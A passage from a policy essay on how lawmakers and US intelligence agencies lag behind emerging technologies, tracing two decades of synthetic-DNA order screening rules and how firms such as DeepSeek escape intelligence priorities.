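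Her count gives a minor procedural change the same weight as a reorganisation, and it doesn't measure whether the advice was good. She acknowledges that it also misses reforms that nobody had recommended. And she chose the case because it ended in disaster. She had first hoped to compare agencies that adapted well with agencies that adapted badly, but the officials and experts she asked said that none had done particularly well. That fits her theory but leaves her without a success to test it against. Her theory allows for reform after a crisis, and Congress did create the post of Director of National Intelligence in 2004, after nearly 3,000 people had died. Waiting for a crisis involving engineered viruses could do far more harm.

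### The case for waiting

Bennett Moses distrusts the image of a race between law and technology because it implies that the progress of each can be measured on the same scale. Most inventions need no new law. She notes in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* that killing is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a new device. Similarly, someone who releases an engineered virus to kill people, or uses an AI model to break into a bank, already commits a serious crime. If the law lacks anything, it is a duty that applies earlier, such as testing a model or reporting an accident.

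Courts can often adapt existing law, though not always smoothly. Bennett Moses recounts the case of a divorcing couple in Tennessee who disagreed about their frozen embryos. The trial judge treated the embryos as children and awarded custody to the wife. An appeal court gave the couple joint control. The state's supreme court then decided that embryos were neither persons nor property and weighed the interests of the two adults.

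Dickinson thinks this kind of gradual adjustment is usually better than a new statute. Legislators who act early have to guess where a technology is going. Their rules can freeze an immature design and tend to favour large companies, which have the most influence over the drafting. *Regulation of Inchoate Technologies* (2010) likewise argues that technologies still taking shape need different, and probably less, regulation.

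This argument is persuasive for the disputes Dickinson has in mind, such as defamation by chatbots and deceptive website design, because a court can award damages for those harms. It is much less persuasive for an engineered epidemic. No defendant could compensate for millions of deaths, and investigators might never find out who was responsible.

The case for waiting concerns rules that bind companies, but an intelligence agency can study a technology for years without regulating anyone. Officials who plan to wait also need to know when to stop. Andrew Askland, introducing the collection by Marchant and colleagues, adds that officials who follow a technology from the beginning understand it more easily when it arrives and can raise concerns before designs become difficult to change.

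### Slow, unaware, divided or unwilling

A rule may be missing because officials were slow, didn't know about the problem, couldn't agree or preferred to leave things alone. The absence of a rule doesn't reveal which of these happened, but the record usually does. The European Commission left general-purpose models out of its 2021 proposal because it didn't foresee them becoming a mass product. The health department knew about SARS but was slow to list it.

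California's legislature passed a bill on the safety of large AI models in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month, partly because a rule for the largest and most expensive models might miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. He signed a narrower law a year later. The delay came from disagreement over what the law should require, including which models it should cover.

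President Trump revoked the existing reporting duty for AI developers in January 2025, so its absence is not a result of slow government.

Governments can hire more scientists to fill gaps in knowledge and simplify procedures to act faster, but neither step settles disagreements about how much risk to accept. Zegart's *September 11 and the Adaptation Failure of U.S. Intelligence Agencies* argues that before September 2001 policymakers knew about the terrorist threat and knew that the agencies needed to change, so better information alone would not have been enough. Congress has been in a similar position on AI. Dickinson cites a tally of more than 150 federal AI bills in the Congress of 2023 and 2024, which passed no general law on the subject. Its members were plainly aware of AI but disagreed about what to do or had other priorities, so Matheny's phrase about technology outpacing policy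 does not describe this case well.

### China's fast rules, and what they cost

China's government faces fewer vetoes. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release. It accepted comments until 10 May and issued the final version with six other agencies in July. The rules took effect on 15 August.

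The regulator had a head start because it could rely on existing data and cybersecurity laws, and it reused a register of algorithms it had built for its 2022 rules on recommendation systems. The legislature didn't need to vote. The regulator also labelled the rules "interim", which made them easier to revise, much as Collingridge would have advised.

The draft was visibly rushed. It required AI output to be true and accurate, which no language model developer could guarantee, and gave companies three months to retrain a model that had produced forbidden content. After the comment period, the regulator asked only for effective measures to improve accuracy, dropped the three-month deadline, and exempted systems that a company doesn't offer to the public. The consultation removed some of the worst mistakes and took only a month.

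Chinese AI providers must still uphold "core socialist values", and a service that could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment. Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until the end of August. DeepSeek and Alibaba still went on to build some of the world's best open-weight models, though nobody can say what the industry would have built without the rules. Chinese users lost more than the industry did, because the rules extended political censorship to a new medium.

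Censorship also helps explain the speed. Officials had policed online speech for years and knew what they wanted to forbid. The rules did not require testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or attack a network, the kinds of harm Matheny had described to Congress that February. China was also slow to govern AI more broadly. The State Council, China's cabinet, planned in 2023 to send a draft AI law to the legislature, but two years later it had not done so.

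## What does the history of DNA-order screening show?

American officials dealing with synthetic DNA have long known what they wanted to prevent. In December 2006, a federal advisory board recommended that they set compulsory standards for screening DNA orders, and several suppliers were already screening theirs. The White House didn't issue a policy with outside verification and penalties until 5 November 2026, and that policy won't be fully in force until October 2027.

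### How a supplier checks an order

DNA-order screening takes place before a supplier ships the DNA that a biologist has ordered. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known organisms. Under the "best match" method, which the US government recommended in 2010, the software flags an order that resembles a regulated pathogen or toxin more closely than anything else on record. An expert may then review the order, because the match may be to an ordinary gene that a dangerous microbe shares with harmless relatives.

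The supplier also checks the customer. It confirms the buyer's name, institution and address, looks for them on sanctions lists and, if the sequence is worrying, asks what they plan to do with it. Neither the sequence check nor the customer check is enough alone. A vaccine laboratory may have an excellent reason to order a gene from a dangerous virus, but someone with no scientific record who wants the same gene sent to a private house probably doesn't.

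In June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* invented a company and ordered a fragment of the smallpox genome to a house in London. The fragment was 78 letters long, out of about 185,000, and scientists had advised him on keeping the hazard low. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) points out that many suppliers then screened only some orders or none. It adds that some biosecurity specialists were less worried, because obtaining short pieces of DNA is only the start of a long and difficult process.

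If screening is voluntary, a buyer turned away by one supplier can try another. Each supplier sees only its own orders, so nobody can notice a suspicious pattern across several suppliers. Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, can let buyers bypass suppliers altogether. A competitor can also undercut a careful supplier by skipping expert review of flagged orders. That review takes a growing share of the cost because the price of DNA has fallen far more than the experts' wages.

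A voluntary system also makes it hard to know how well suppliers are screening orders. In May 2024 Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and two colleagues reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had been willing to provide DNA from which a skilled person could reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus. The industry's main consortium called the study misleading because the suppliers knew that the orders came from prominent MIT laboratories. This is a reasonable defence of the customer check, which should approve a well-known laboratory, but it does much less to show whether the software would have caught the same order from a stranger. The two sides could disagree partly because no government had set a test that screening systems had to pass.

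### Suppliers write the first rules

The risk became public in 2002, when scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook reported making infectious poliovirus without starting from natural virus. Eckard Wimmer, one of the scientists, said they meant the work as a warning. Two years later, the Harvard biologist George Church proposed that DNA suppliers screen every order, that government license the machines and chemicals, and that a clearinghouse look for related orders placed with different suppliers.

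Congress acted early, but clumsily. In December 2004 it made unauthorised synthesis of the smallpox virus a crime, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. Its definition of the virus covered any virus with at least 85% of the same gene sequence, arguably including the one used to make smallpox vaccine. Suppliers feared that an innocent order could involve them in a serious felony. In 2006 seven of them formed a consortium, partly to head off more laws like this one. They worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious orders, but the consortium relied on volunteers and eventually lapsed.

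In December 2006, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal board, recommended compulsory common standards and said that federally funded researchers should buy only from suppliers that met them. A working group of federal agencies took up the report in June 2007 and chose voluntary guidance instead. Its members reasoned that guidance would be easier to update than a law and wouldn't require a new regulatory apparatus.

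While the agencies deliberated, the suppliers disagreed about how to screen orders. In 2009 two of the largest proposed an automatic check against a preselected, continually updated list of worrying sequences. Without human review, it would have been faster and cheaper. Critics said it would catch less than many companies' existing methods, and the two suppliers withdrew the proposal within months. On 19 November 2009 five suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Its protocol required them to screen every order, have an expert review possible pathogens and keep records for eight years.

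Eight days later, the health department, HHS, published its draft, *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009). The final version, which followed in October 2010, listed more warning signs in a customer's behaviour than the IGSC did, but its standard for screening sequences was lower in some respects. According to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*, the government's method used only the closest match, while IGSC members had a person assess the whole list of matches.

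### Thirteen years without a revision

HHS had promised to review the guidance regularly. In 2015 the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, found that most suppliers complied with it and suggested, as the advisory board had, that the federal government use its research grants to get the rest to comply. The IGSC updated its own protocol in 2017. In January 2018 Canadian scientists published a method for making horsepox, a relative of smallpox. Many specialists had thought this infeasible because the virus has a large genome.

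The White House began a review of the guidance that year. HHS held several meetings, and then the work stopped. It resumed in August 2020 with 25 questions to the public. A draft came out in April 2022, and the final text, HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), on 13 October 2023, almost exactly 13 years after the first. (Nucleic acids are DNA and its chemical relative RNA.)

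The revision lowered the minimum length of sequence that suppliers should be able to catch from 200 letters to 50. It also added RNA and single-stranded DNA, extended screening to dangerous sequences from unregulated organisms, and gave responsibilities to laboratories and makers of benchtop machines. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* (Sharkey, Lekveishvili and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by HHS staff, describes a comprehensive process driven by stakeholders. Consulting that widely takes time, but scientists had already raised some of the main criticisms at a public meeting in January 2010, where they objected to the 200-letter limit and asked whether a list of regulated pathogens was enough.

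Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, welcomed the 2010 guidance because officials could adapt it as techniques changed, and she advised against stricter oversight. By 2021 she was testifying in favour of a Maryland bill requiring suppliers to be certified. The bill's sponsors withdrew it after the state's technology trade association argued that the matter needed federal regulation. The guidance was easy to correct, which Collingridge would have favoured, but for most of a decade nobody seriously tried to correct it.

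### One order revokes another

The government then moved faster. On 30 October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write a screening framework. OSTP released the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) six months later, on 29 April, and officials revised it in September. The framework made federal research money conditional on buying from suppliers that screened, as the advisory board had recommended more than 17 years earlier.

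The requirement to screen sequences of 200 letters or more was due to take effect on 26 April 2025, and the stricter 50-letter standard was to follow in October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

Suppliers would declare their own compliance. NIST was supposed to write technical specifications and the Department of Homeland Security to design stress tests, but neither had finished when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

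On 5 May 2025, nine days after the first stage was due, Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety of biological research. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) called the framework inadequate because it relied on self-reporting, which was a fair criticism. The order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, gave OSTP 90 days, until early August 2025, to revise or replace the framework. A strategy for research without federal money was due by November.

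Both deadlines passed, and it was unclear what applied in the meantime. Epstein and colleagues read the order as rescinding the framework, while *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* treats the framework as remaining in effect until its replacement arrived. HHS said only, on ASPR's web page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, that agencies would revise or replace it. Some researchers thought even the 2023 guidance had lapsed.

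The White House had also lost many of the people who might have written the replacement. About 30 people worked on its biosecurity team at the end of Biden's term, according to an August 2026 *Washington Post* investigation relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*. The new administration cut the team, and at times nobody at the White House worked only on biosecurity. An official said the administration had been developing policy for over a year, but did not answer questions about staffing.

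### A flaw in the software

In October 2025 a team that included scientists from Microsoft and the DNA suppliers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies reported that AI protein-design tools could produce dangerous sequences that some screening programs missed. The team helped develop a fix, and when they repeated the test, the repaired software flagged all but 3% of the dangerous sequences.

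The suppliers and researchers could fix the software without waiting for a law, but no federal body could require every supplier to install the fix. The government set out its plan to test screening software against a national standard in the November 2026 policy, 13 months after publication.

### The policies of July and November 2026

Executive Order 14292 had also asked for a new policy on risky experiments within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The policy came out in July 2026, about ten months late. It ends federal support for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning certain work that makes a pathogen more harmful or better at spreading, and tightens control of some foreign collaborations. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight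 of foreign collaboration* reported that agencies would apply the policy from mid-November. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's broad categories could obstruct work on infectious diseases.

This policy governs what scientists may do with a pathogen, not who may buy DNA. It covers plans to build a dangerous agent designed on a computer. It generally does not cover purely computational work, including developing design software, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) explains.

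The National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening followed on 5 November, 18 months after an order that had set a three-month deadline. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another institution, will have to buy any synthetic DNA, RNA or benchtop synthesisers from approved suppliers. To be approved, a supplier must screen every order of 50 letters or more with software that NIST has verified. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. HHS and the Department of Agriculture will maintain the public list of suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026), a guide for research institutions.

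*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the security nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes several improvements on the 2024 framework. NIST will test screening systems by trying to defeat them, rather than relying on suppliers' claims. New benchtop machines must not run any job that verified software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years.

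Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals fall outside the policy. An estimated quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The policy encourages suppliers to screen all orders, but nothing requires them to, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to bear the cost. The policy's duties apply to suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily to developers of AI models or design software.

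*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science* magazine, includes specialists' first reactions to the policy. Esvelt thought it would make misuse harder but worried about orders shorter than the 50-letter limit. Gronvall pointed out that the policy covers new benchtop machines but only encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many already in use. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, called the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress, but warned that NIST had a lot to do in a short time and no certainty of funding.

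### Where the time went

Counting from the advisory board's report to the month when the new policy takes full effect gives 250 months, or nearly 21 years.

| Period | Months | Federal action |
|---|---|---|
| December 2006 to October 2010 | 46 | Agencies consider the report and write voluntary guidance |
| October 2010 to August 2020 | 118 | The guidance stands; a review begins in 2018 and stalls |
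| August 2020 to October 2023 | 38 | HHS consults the public and revises the guidance |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | 18 | OSTP ties research money to screening; the first stage falls due |
| April 2025 to October 2027 | 30 | A new administration replaces the framework and phases in its own |

The first screening guidance went unrevised for nearly half of the time. Moving from one administration's framework to the next took 30 months, about an eighth of the total, but not all of that was wasted because the new framework is stronger.

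A lack of expertise explains some of the early caution. The advisory board said that scientists disagreed about how to define a dangerous sequence, and in 2010 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, found that nobody could reliably predict from a sequence whether an organism would cause disease. Officials therefore had good reason not to promise a complete list of dangerous sequences. But the voluntary guidance recommended that suppliers screen for pathogens the law already regulated, and officials could have required them to do so. Expertise became scarce again in 2025, this time after the government cut experts it already employed.

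A lack of legal authority only partly explains the government's delay. The federal government could always attach conditions to its grants, and once a president asked for a framework, OSTP produced one in six months without a new law. Grant conditions give the government considerable leverage because, by one estimate, federally funded institutions make up about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA. Congress would probably have to pass a law to bind everyone else. The bills on gene synthesis that members introduced in 2023 have not become law. Neither has a January 2026 bill from Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, which would require every supplier in the American market to screen orders.

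Concern for industry influenced the early choices. The 2007 working group wanted to balance security against innovation, and HHS later rejected a more thorough method of comparing sequences partly because it would have needed much more expert labour. Some specialists considered the danger small, and a few still think that screening requirements are largely for show. To the extent that officials agreed with them, the lack of a rule reflected a judgement about risk and is weak evidence that government was slow.

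By 2026 much of the industry wanted a rule. An open letter published on 3 June asked Congress to require screening for DNA orders and for the equipment that makes DNA, as GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of American DNA manufacturers, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a page by one of the organisers. Companies that already pay for screening benefit if their competitors must pay too. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) support a mandate in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, but warn that large suppliers can absorb the cost more easily than small ones. AI companies may also prefer a check at the DNA supplier to a stricter duty on themselves. Still,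 united industry opposition is unlikely to explain Congress's delay.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain published screening guidance on 8 October 2024, three months after a change of government, so a new administration doesn't have to delay such work for long. It closely resembles the 2023 American guidance, and asks suppliers to verify every customer and have customers update their details every 18 months. But it is voluntary, and British officials lack the leverage that American officials get from research grants.

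The European Commission went further in December 2025, when it proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory for every business selling synthetic DNA or RNA in the European Union. National authorities would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5% of their annual worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. If the Act is adopted then, Europe could have a law covering private buyers in the same year that the American policy takes full effect for federally funded buyers.

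## How do commercial technologies escape intelligence priorities?

Officials knew what they feared from DNA orders and worked on the remedy for two decades. An intelligence agency can have a more basic problem when a company is developing something important and no official has thought to ask about it. Matheny told the House committee that this is often the case with firms working on AI and synthetic biology, because they fall outside the priorities that direct intelligence collection. ODNI keeps its ranking of those priorities secret, but its published rules for making the ranking help explain how agencies could miss a company.

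### From a grid to a budget

President George W. Bush ordered the National Intelligence Priorities Framework in February 2003. NSA's *NIPF* (2003), a staff note from that April, describes a matrix that links intelligence issues to places or organisations. Officials rank the pairings that matter to them, such as missile development in a particular country.

In 2013 *Der Spiegel* reported on a list of intelligence priorities that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked. The list scored topics in each country from 1, the most important, to 5. German foreign policy got a 3 and new technologies in Germany got a 4.

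Below the President's top tier, much depends on officials called national intelligence managers, who each look after a region or a subject. They propose new priorities, and also topics that agencies should de-emphasise. Under ODNI's directive, agency heads base their own proposals on "customer needs, or known information gaps". (A customer is an official who uses intelligence.)

Under that wording, nobody has grounds to propose a subject unless a customer has asked about it or an analyst has recognised it as a gap. The experts who weigh proposals each cover a topic already on the list, so an unlisted subject has no expert to argue for it. The director can change priorities at any time, but that helps only if somebody notices the need first.

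A topic's rank then affects agencies' daily work. A board of officials reviews whether satellites, informants and intercepts are working on the right things, and recommends changes. ODNI keeps a library of the resulting intelligence reports, which lets it track how much each agency has produced on each priority. The director reports to the President every year on how well the agencies have responded. The ranking informs budgets, but the directive contains no formula for converting a rank into money. Even so, a manager who moves five analysts from a high-ranked topic to an unlisted one will look less responsive that year, regardless of what the analysts find.

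### How a company drops out

The grid is suited to tracking governments and armed groups. ODNI can list a company as an organisation of interest, but officials usually notice a company because of its government, for instance when it supplies an army. They have little reason to look at a firm that has no military customers and is based in a country friendly to the United States.

The law also restricts intelligence work on American companies. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, defines foreign intelligence as information about foreign governments, organisations and people. A company incorporated in the United States counts as a "US person" unless a foreign government directs and controls it. Agencies may gather information about US persons only for certain purposes and under procedures approved by the Attorney General. Published information is one of the permitted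 categories, so a CIA analyst can read an OpenAI paper. But OpenAI's capabilities aren't foreign intelligence, so studying them is not obviously the analyst's job.

*Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, a 2025 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, says intelligence officers face onerous procedures before they can approach people in American industry, because agencies treat the approach itself as foreign intelligence collection. The article calls some of these constraints self-imposed and outdated. ODNI has had a directive on "analytic outreach", meaning conversations between analysts and outside experts, since well before 2025, so the difficulty seems to lie as much in how agencies apply the rules as in the rules themselves.

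Agencies therefore struggle to compare foreign technology with American technology. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Amy Zegart, who counted the failed intelligence reforms before 2001, wrote for Fox News that spy agencies focus on foreign countries and have never developed a robust way to make this comparison, which specialists call a net assessment. An analyst can't tell whether a Chinese model is two months or two years behind without knowing what the best American models can do, and those may still be unreleased.

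Open information is also at a disadvantage because spies exist to get secrets, and journal papers, patents and job advertisements can look like something the customer could have read at home. But when Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee reviewed classified reports from December 2019 and January 2020, they found that the most useful early warnings of COVID-19 came from public reporting, diplomatic cables and medical experts, as Fortune (2023) reported. They saw little sign that the most advanced secret collection was producing anything useful to policymakers. One party wrote the review and it covers only two months, so it can't settle how useful secret sources are in general. It does, however, concern a biological emergency, in which the early evidence was mostly medical and much of it was public.

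Policymakers could correct this by asking, but they tend to ask about what is already in their briefings or the news. A technology policy writer at From the New World recalls never hearing the Chinese AI company DeepSeek mentioned in Washington in 2024. He estimates that common knowledge among academics and engineers takes about two years to reach Washington. This is one person's impression, but he was working on AI policy at the time and would probably have heard if people were discussing the company.

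Urgent issues also crowd out slower-developing ones. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) lists this among the usual causes of surprise and gives the many warnings of a pandemic before COVID-19 as its example. During a war, commanders need answers immediately, so analysts can keep postponing work on a technology that may matter in five years.

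### Feith's threshold

In 2026 David Feith's *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age* described a related problem to the House committee that Matheny had addressed. Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a conservative research organisation, focused on counterintelligence, the work of protecting people and secrets from foreign spies. He therefore discussed American companies that the government should protect, while Matheny had mostly discussed foreign companies that it should study. Agencies can overlook both kinds of company for the same reasons.

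Feith argues that a start-up can become strategically important very quickly, for example when a prototype suddenly works or a new material turns out to be essential for making missiles. Chinese intelligence then has strong reason to want the technology of a company that few security officials had any reason to know about six months earlier. He calls this point the counterintelligence threshold, and says that Washington has no systematic way of recognising when a company crosses it. Officials find out because the company wins a defence contract, happens to know the right person in government, suffers a break-in or discovers a disloyal employee. Meanwhile, he says, China is looking for such companies through investors, research partners, suppliers and recruiters.

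He proposed that the intelligence agencies lead a standing effort, with the FBI and several departments, to identify these companies. The government would first offer optional help, such as threat briefings, a named contact and a security check. Companies would face firm obligations later, if they took on classified or sensitive government work.

In October 2021 the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, part of ODNI, began a campaign to warn companies and universities in five fields, including AI and the bioeconomy, about foreign spying. But a campaign aimed at a whole field doesn't identify which company in it has just built a working prototype.

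Feith also doesn't explain how anyone would identify such a technology. He refers to "identifiable thresholds" but doesn't say what they are. In AI, officials could perhaps use computing power or test scores, though both are flawed measures. A numerical threshold is much harder to set for a new material or enzyme, and the founders themselves may not know how important their work is. His proposal also creates a security risk, because a government list of small companies worth protecting would show thieves which ones to target.

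### An invented start-up

Suppose two chemists start a company called Tern in Singapore. Their enzyme makes a strand of DNA 10,000 letters long in one run, compared with a few hundred for ordinary chemical methods. They open a research laboratory in San Diego as an American subsidiary and publish their method in a journal.

The framework very likely has a square for biological weapons in North Korea, and it may have one for biotechnology in China. Tern fits neither, because it has no weapons and Singapore is friendly.

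An analyst who works on biological weapons happens to read the paper. She notices that 10,000 letters is longer than the poliovirus genome and writes a short note. No customer has asked for it, and few people read it. She still needs to know how many mistakes the enzyme makes, since a strand full of errors is useless to a weapon maker. The people who can tell her are in San Diego and work for what the law calls a US person, so she asks for permission to contact them. While her agency's lawyers consider the request, a war starts in the Middle East and her manager moves her to chemical weapons for four months.

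Tern sells 60 machines. Two years after the paper, a Chinese drug company buys the right to make the enzyme, and a Commerce Department official reads about the deal in a newspaper. He asks the agencies what the enzyme can do. They now have a question from an official about a country that is certainly on the priorities grid. Collectors start work within weeks, but by then Tern's engineers have trained the buyer's staff.

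Someone could have caught this at several points, but the rules made the necessary steps optional. The analyst's note might have reached the topic expert, who could have recommended a change, and the director could have approved it the same day. FBI officers could have briefed the San Diego laboratory about its prospective partner if they had known that the laboratory mattered.

The agencies would probably have done better if Tern had been in Shanghai, because analysts already watch Chinese technology and no American subsidiary would have employed the key people. The DeepSeek case shows how much better they might have done.

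### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer in 2023. It released its V3 model in December 2024 and a reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on several tests, and DeepSeek said it had trained V3 for a small fraction of what American companies were spending. On 27 January, the chip maker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company.

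Much about DeepSeek was already public. The Cipher Brief points out that Chinese journalists had profiled the company in 2023, the year it was founded, and described its ambition to build AI as capable as a person. In May 2024 its V2 model started a price war among Chinese AI companies. The next month it released a coding model that, according to a Bloomberg columnist quoted in Institutional Investor, impressed much of the global technology community at a fraction of the usual cost. By that autumn some Pentagon employees had reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot. On 20 November the company put a preview of its reasoning model online, two months before the panic.

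Some of the other clues that commentators found afterwards are less convincing. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), Zhejiang province had given DeepSeek the coveted status of "national high-tech enterprise" by December 2023. More than 400,000 Chinese companies held that status, though. The Cipher Brief mentions the size of DeepSeek's office and Hangzhou's generous subsidies for computing, which would have drawn an analyst's attention to many firms. The models themselves were far better evidence, since anyone could download and test them.

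People who had been following DeepSeek weren't surprised by it. In a podcast by Economy and Zegart (2025), Zegart describes a meeting at Stanford shortly after the panic, where she learned that the university's AI researchers had been following DeepSeek for a couple of years. She says it surprised investors and the CIA, though she doesn't say how she knows about the CIA.

OpenAI also misjudged where its competition would come from. Before it released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it told senior officials that it thought it was four to six months ahead, according to OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan, quoted in The Washington Times (2025). By her count, DeepSeek caught up about five months later, within that estimate, but she said OpenAI hadn't expected the first company to catch up to be Chinese.

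Critics treated the DeepSeek episode as a failure of warning. Tim Fist, a technology policy researcher, told a House hearing in April 2025 that DeepSeek had caught Washington off guard, much as a new Huawei phone had in 2023, even though DeepSeek's research was public and its dependence on American chips was known. The House Select Committee on the CCP recommended that the government prepare for strategic surprise in advanced AI. Langan Riekhof and Lin put DeepSeek in the same category as Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, because each overturned an assumption about what a rival could do. Rice and Zegart more mildly called DeepSeek a near miss.

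It is difficult to say how far the agencies are to blame, because their reports are classified. Outsiders can't tell whether the agencies knew little about DeepSeek, understood it well but didn't think to warn anyone, or warned officials who weren't interested. Langan Riekhof and Lin note that leaders can be surprised after a warning, if it came too early or didn't suit their plans.

One small piece of evidence comes from Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee and one of the few members of Congress entitled to the most sensitive briefings. More than a week after R1 came out, he was still asking whether DeepSeek was as powerful as it claimed, according to Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025). Either nobody had given him a clear answer or he had one he couldn't repeat in public.

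The reaction was also out of proportion to the event. *DeepSeek*, a collection of views from the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy research organisation, records the suspicion that the company used more computing power and money than it admitted. The famous low cost figure covered V3's final training run but not earlier research. Zegart herself says that DeepSeek reproduced what OpenAI had done and made no major engineering advance. Investors, who stood to lose hundreds of billions of dollars, had read the same public sources and missed DeepSeek.

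"Intelligence failure" is a fair description if it means missing public evidence. American policy rested on the belief that China was well behind in AI. Evidence against that belief had been accumulating in public for at least eight months, yet senior officials in two administrations said they were surprised. A good warning in mid-2024 would have given them half a year to ask how many chips DeepSeek had and where they came from. The term is too strong if it means that spies should have stolen some decisive secret, because there was hardly any secret to steal apart from those details about the chips.

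DeepSeek is therefore decent evidence for Matheny's claim, although it was a Chinese company in a field that Washington already cared about. A company like Tern would have been much easier to miss.

### What the 2026 assessment reveals

The intelligence agencies' annual unclassified report on threats is the best public clue to their priorities, though a poor substitute for the framework. In the *Annual Threat Assessment* for March 2026, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) gave AI its own heading in a short technology chapter that also covers quantum computing. AI is far more prominent than it was in 2024 or 2025, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026).

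The agencies call AI a defining technology of the century and China the most capable competitor, one that aims to displace the United States as the leader in AI by 2030. They note that armies have used AI in recent conflicts to influence targeting, and warn that humans must keep control of it. The passage is mostly about countries and doesn't name any AI company, Chinese or American, or say what any particular model can do.

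Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, presented the assessment to the Senate. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, Gabbard (2026) said the assessment followed the order of the President's National Security Strategy. She began with migration and drug gangs, and addressed AI as a separate subject after terrorism, missiles, cyberattacks and the Arctic. Her example of AI in cybercrime was an August 2025 extortion campaign against hospitals, governments and religious institutions. It closely matches one that Anthropic had described publicly that same month. The company had found that a criminal was using its model, and could see the misuse directly.

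Biotechnology gets a single bullet point, near the end of the pages on weapons of mass destruction. In it, the agencies say that advances in fields including synthetic biology and genome editing "could lead to novel biological threats" or make an accidental release more likely. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, had already listed genome editing under weapons of mass destruction in the 2016 assessment. That category suits a government laboratory working on anthrax, but it fits a commercial supplier badly because an analyst looking for weapons programmes will not find one there.

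Disinformation, by contrast, has received less attention. Matheny named it among the dangers of AI in 2023, and intelligence leaders discussed it at length before the Senate in 2024. Defense One found no meaningful mention of it in the 2026 assessment or hearing, and links this to the administration's wider retreat from efforts against misinformation. Political leaders set intelligence priorities, so a topic the agencies already know about can be dropped because those leaders no longer want to hear about it.

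The page count is weak evidence of intelligence priorities. The assessment concentrates on the coming year, which leaves less room for slow-developing technologies, and the agencies wrote it during a war with Iran. The classified framework may well rank Chinese AI laboratories near the top. The CIA set up a mission centre for technology in October 2021, more than a year before Matheny spoke. In April 2026, according to Feith, the White House said it had information that groups mainly in China were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to copy the abilities of American models. This suggests that someone in government was watching these groups, although American companies may have supplied the information. By October the Director of National Intelligence was also the government's coordinator with AI companies.

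Matheny's claim no longer holds for AI as a whole, though it may still hold for particular firms that aren't yet famous. The public evidence on synthetic biology still supports him, but it is thin: a bullet point, ten years of filing the subject under weapons, and the absence of anything else. The Cipher Brief argued in 2025 that most collection and analysis still went to traditional threats, but it gave no figures, and the figures are secret.

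### The case against watching more companies

Past abuses are a reason not to let agencies collect on many more companies, even if they miss some now. From 1945 to 1975, the big American telegraph companies gave the NSA and its predecessors copies of international telegrams, including those of ordinary Americans, without warrants. A Senate inquiry exposed this in 1975, and the limits on domestic spying in Reagan's order go back to the reforms that followed. Letting an analyst telephone a laboratory is a much smaller step than intercepting its messages, though a company waiting for an export licence may not feel free to refuse to talk.

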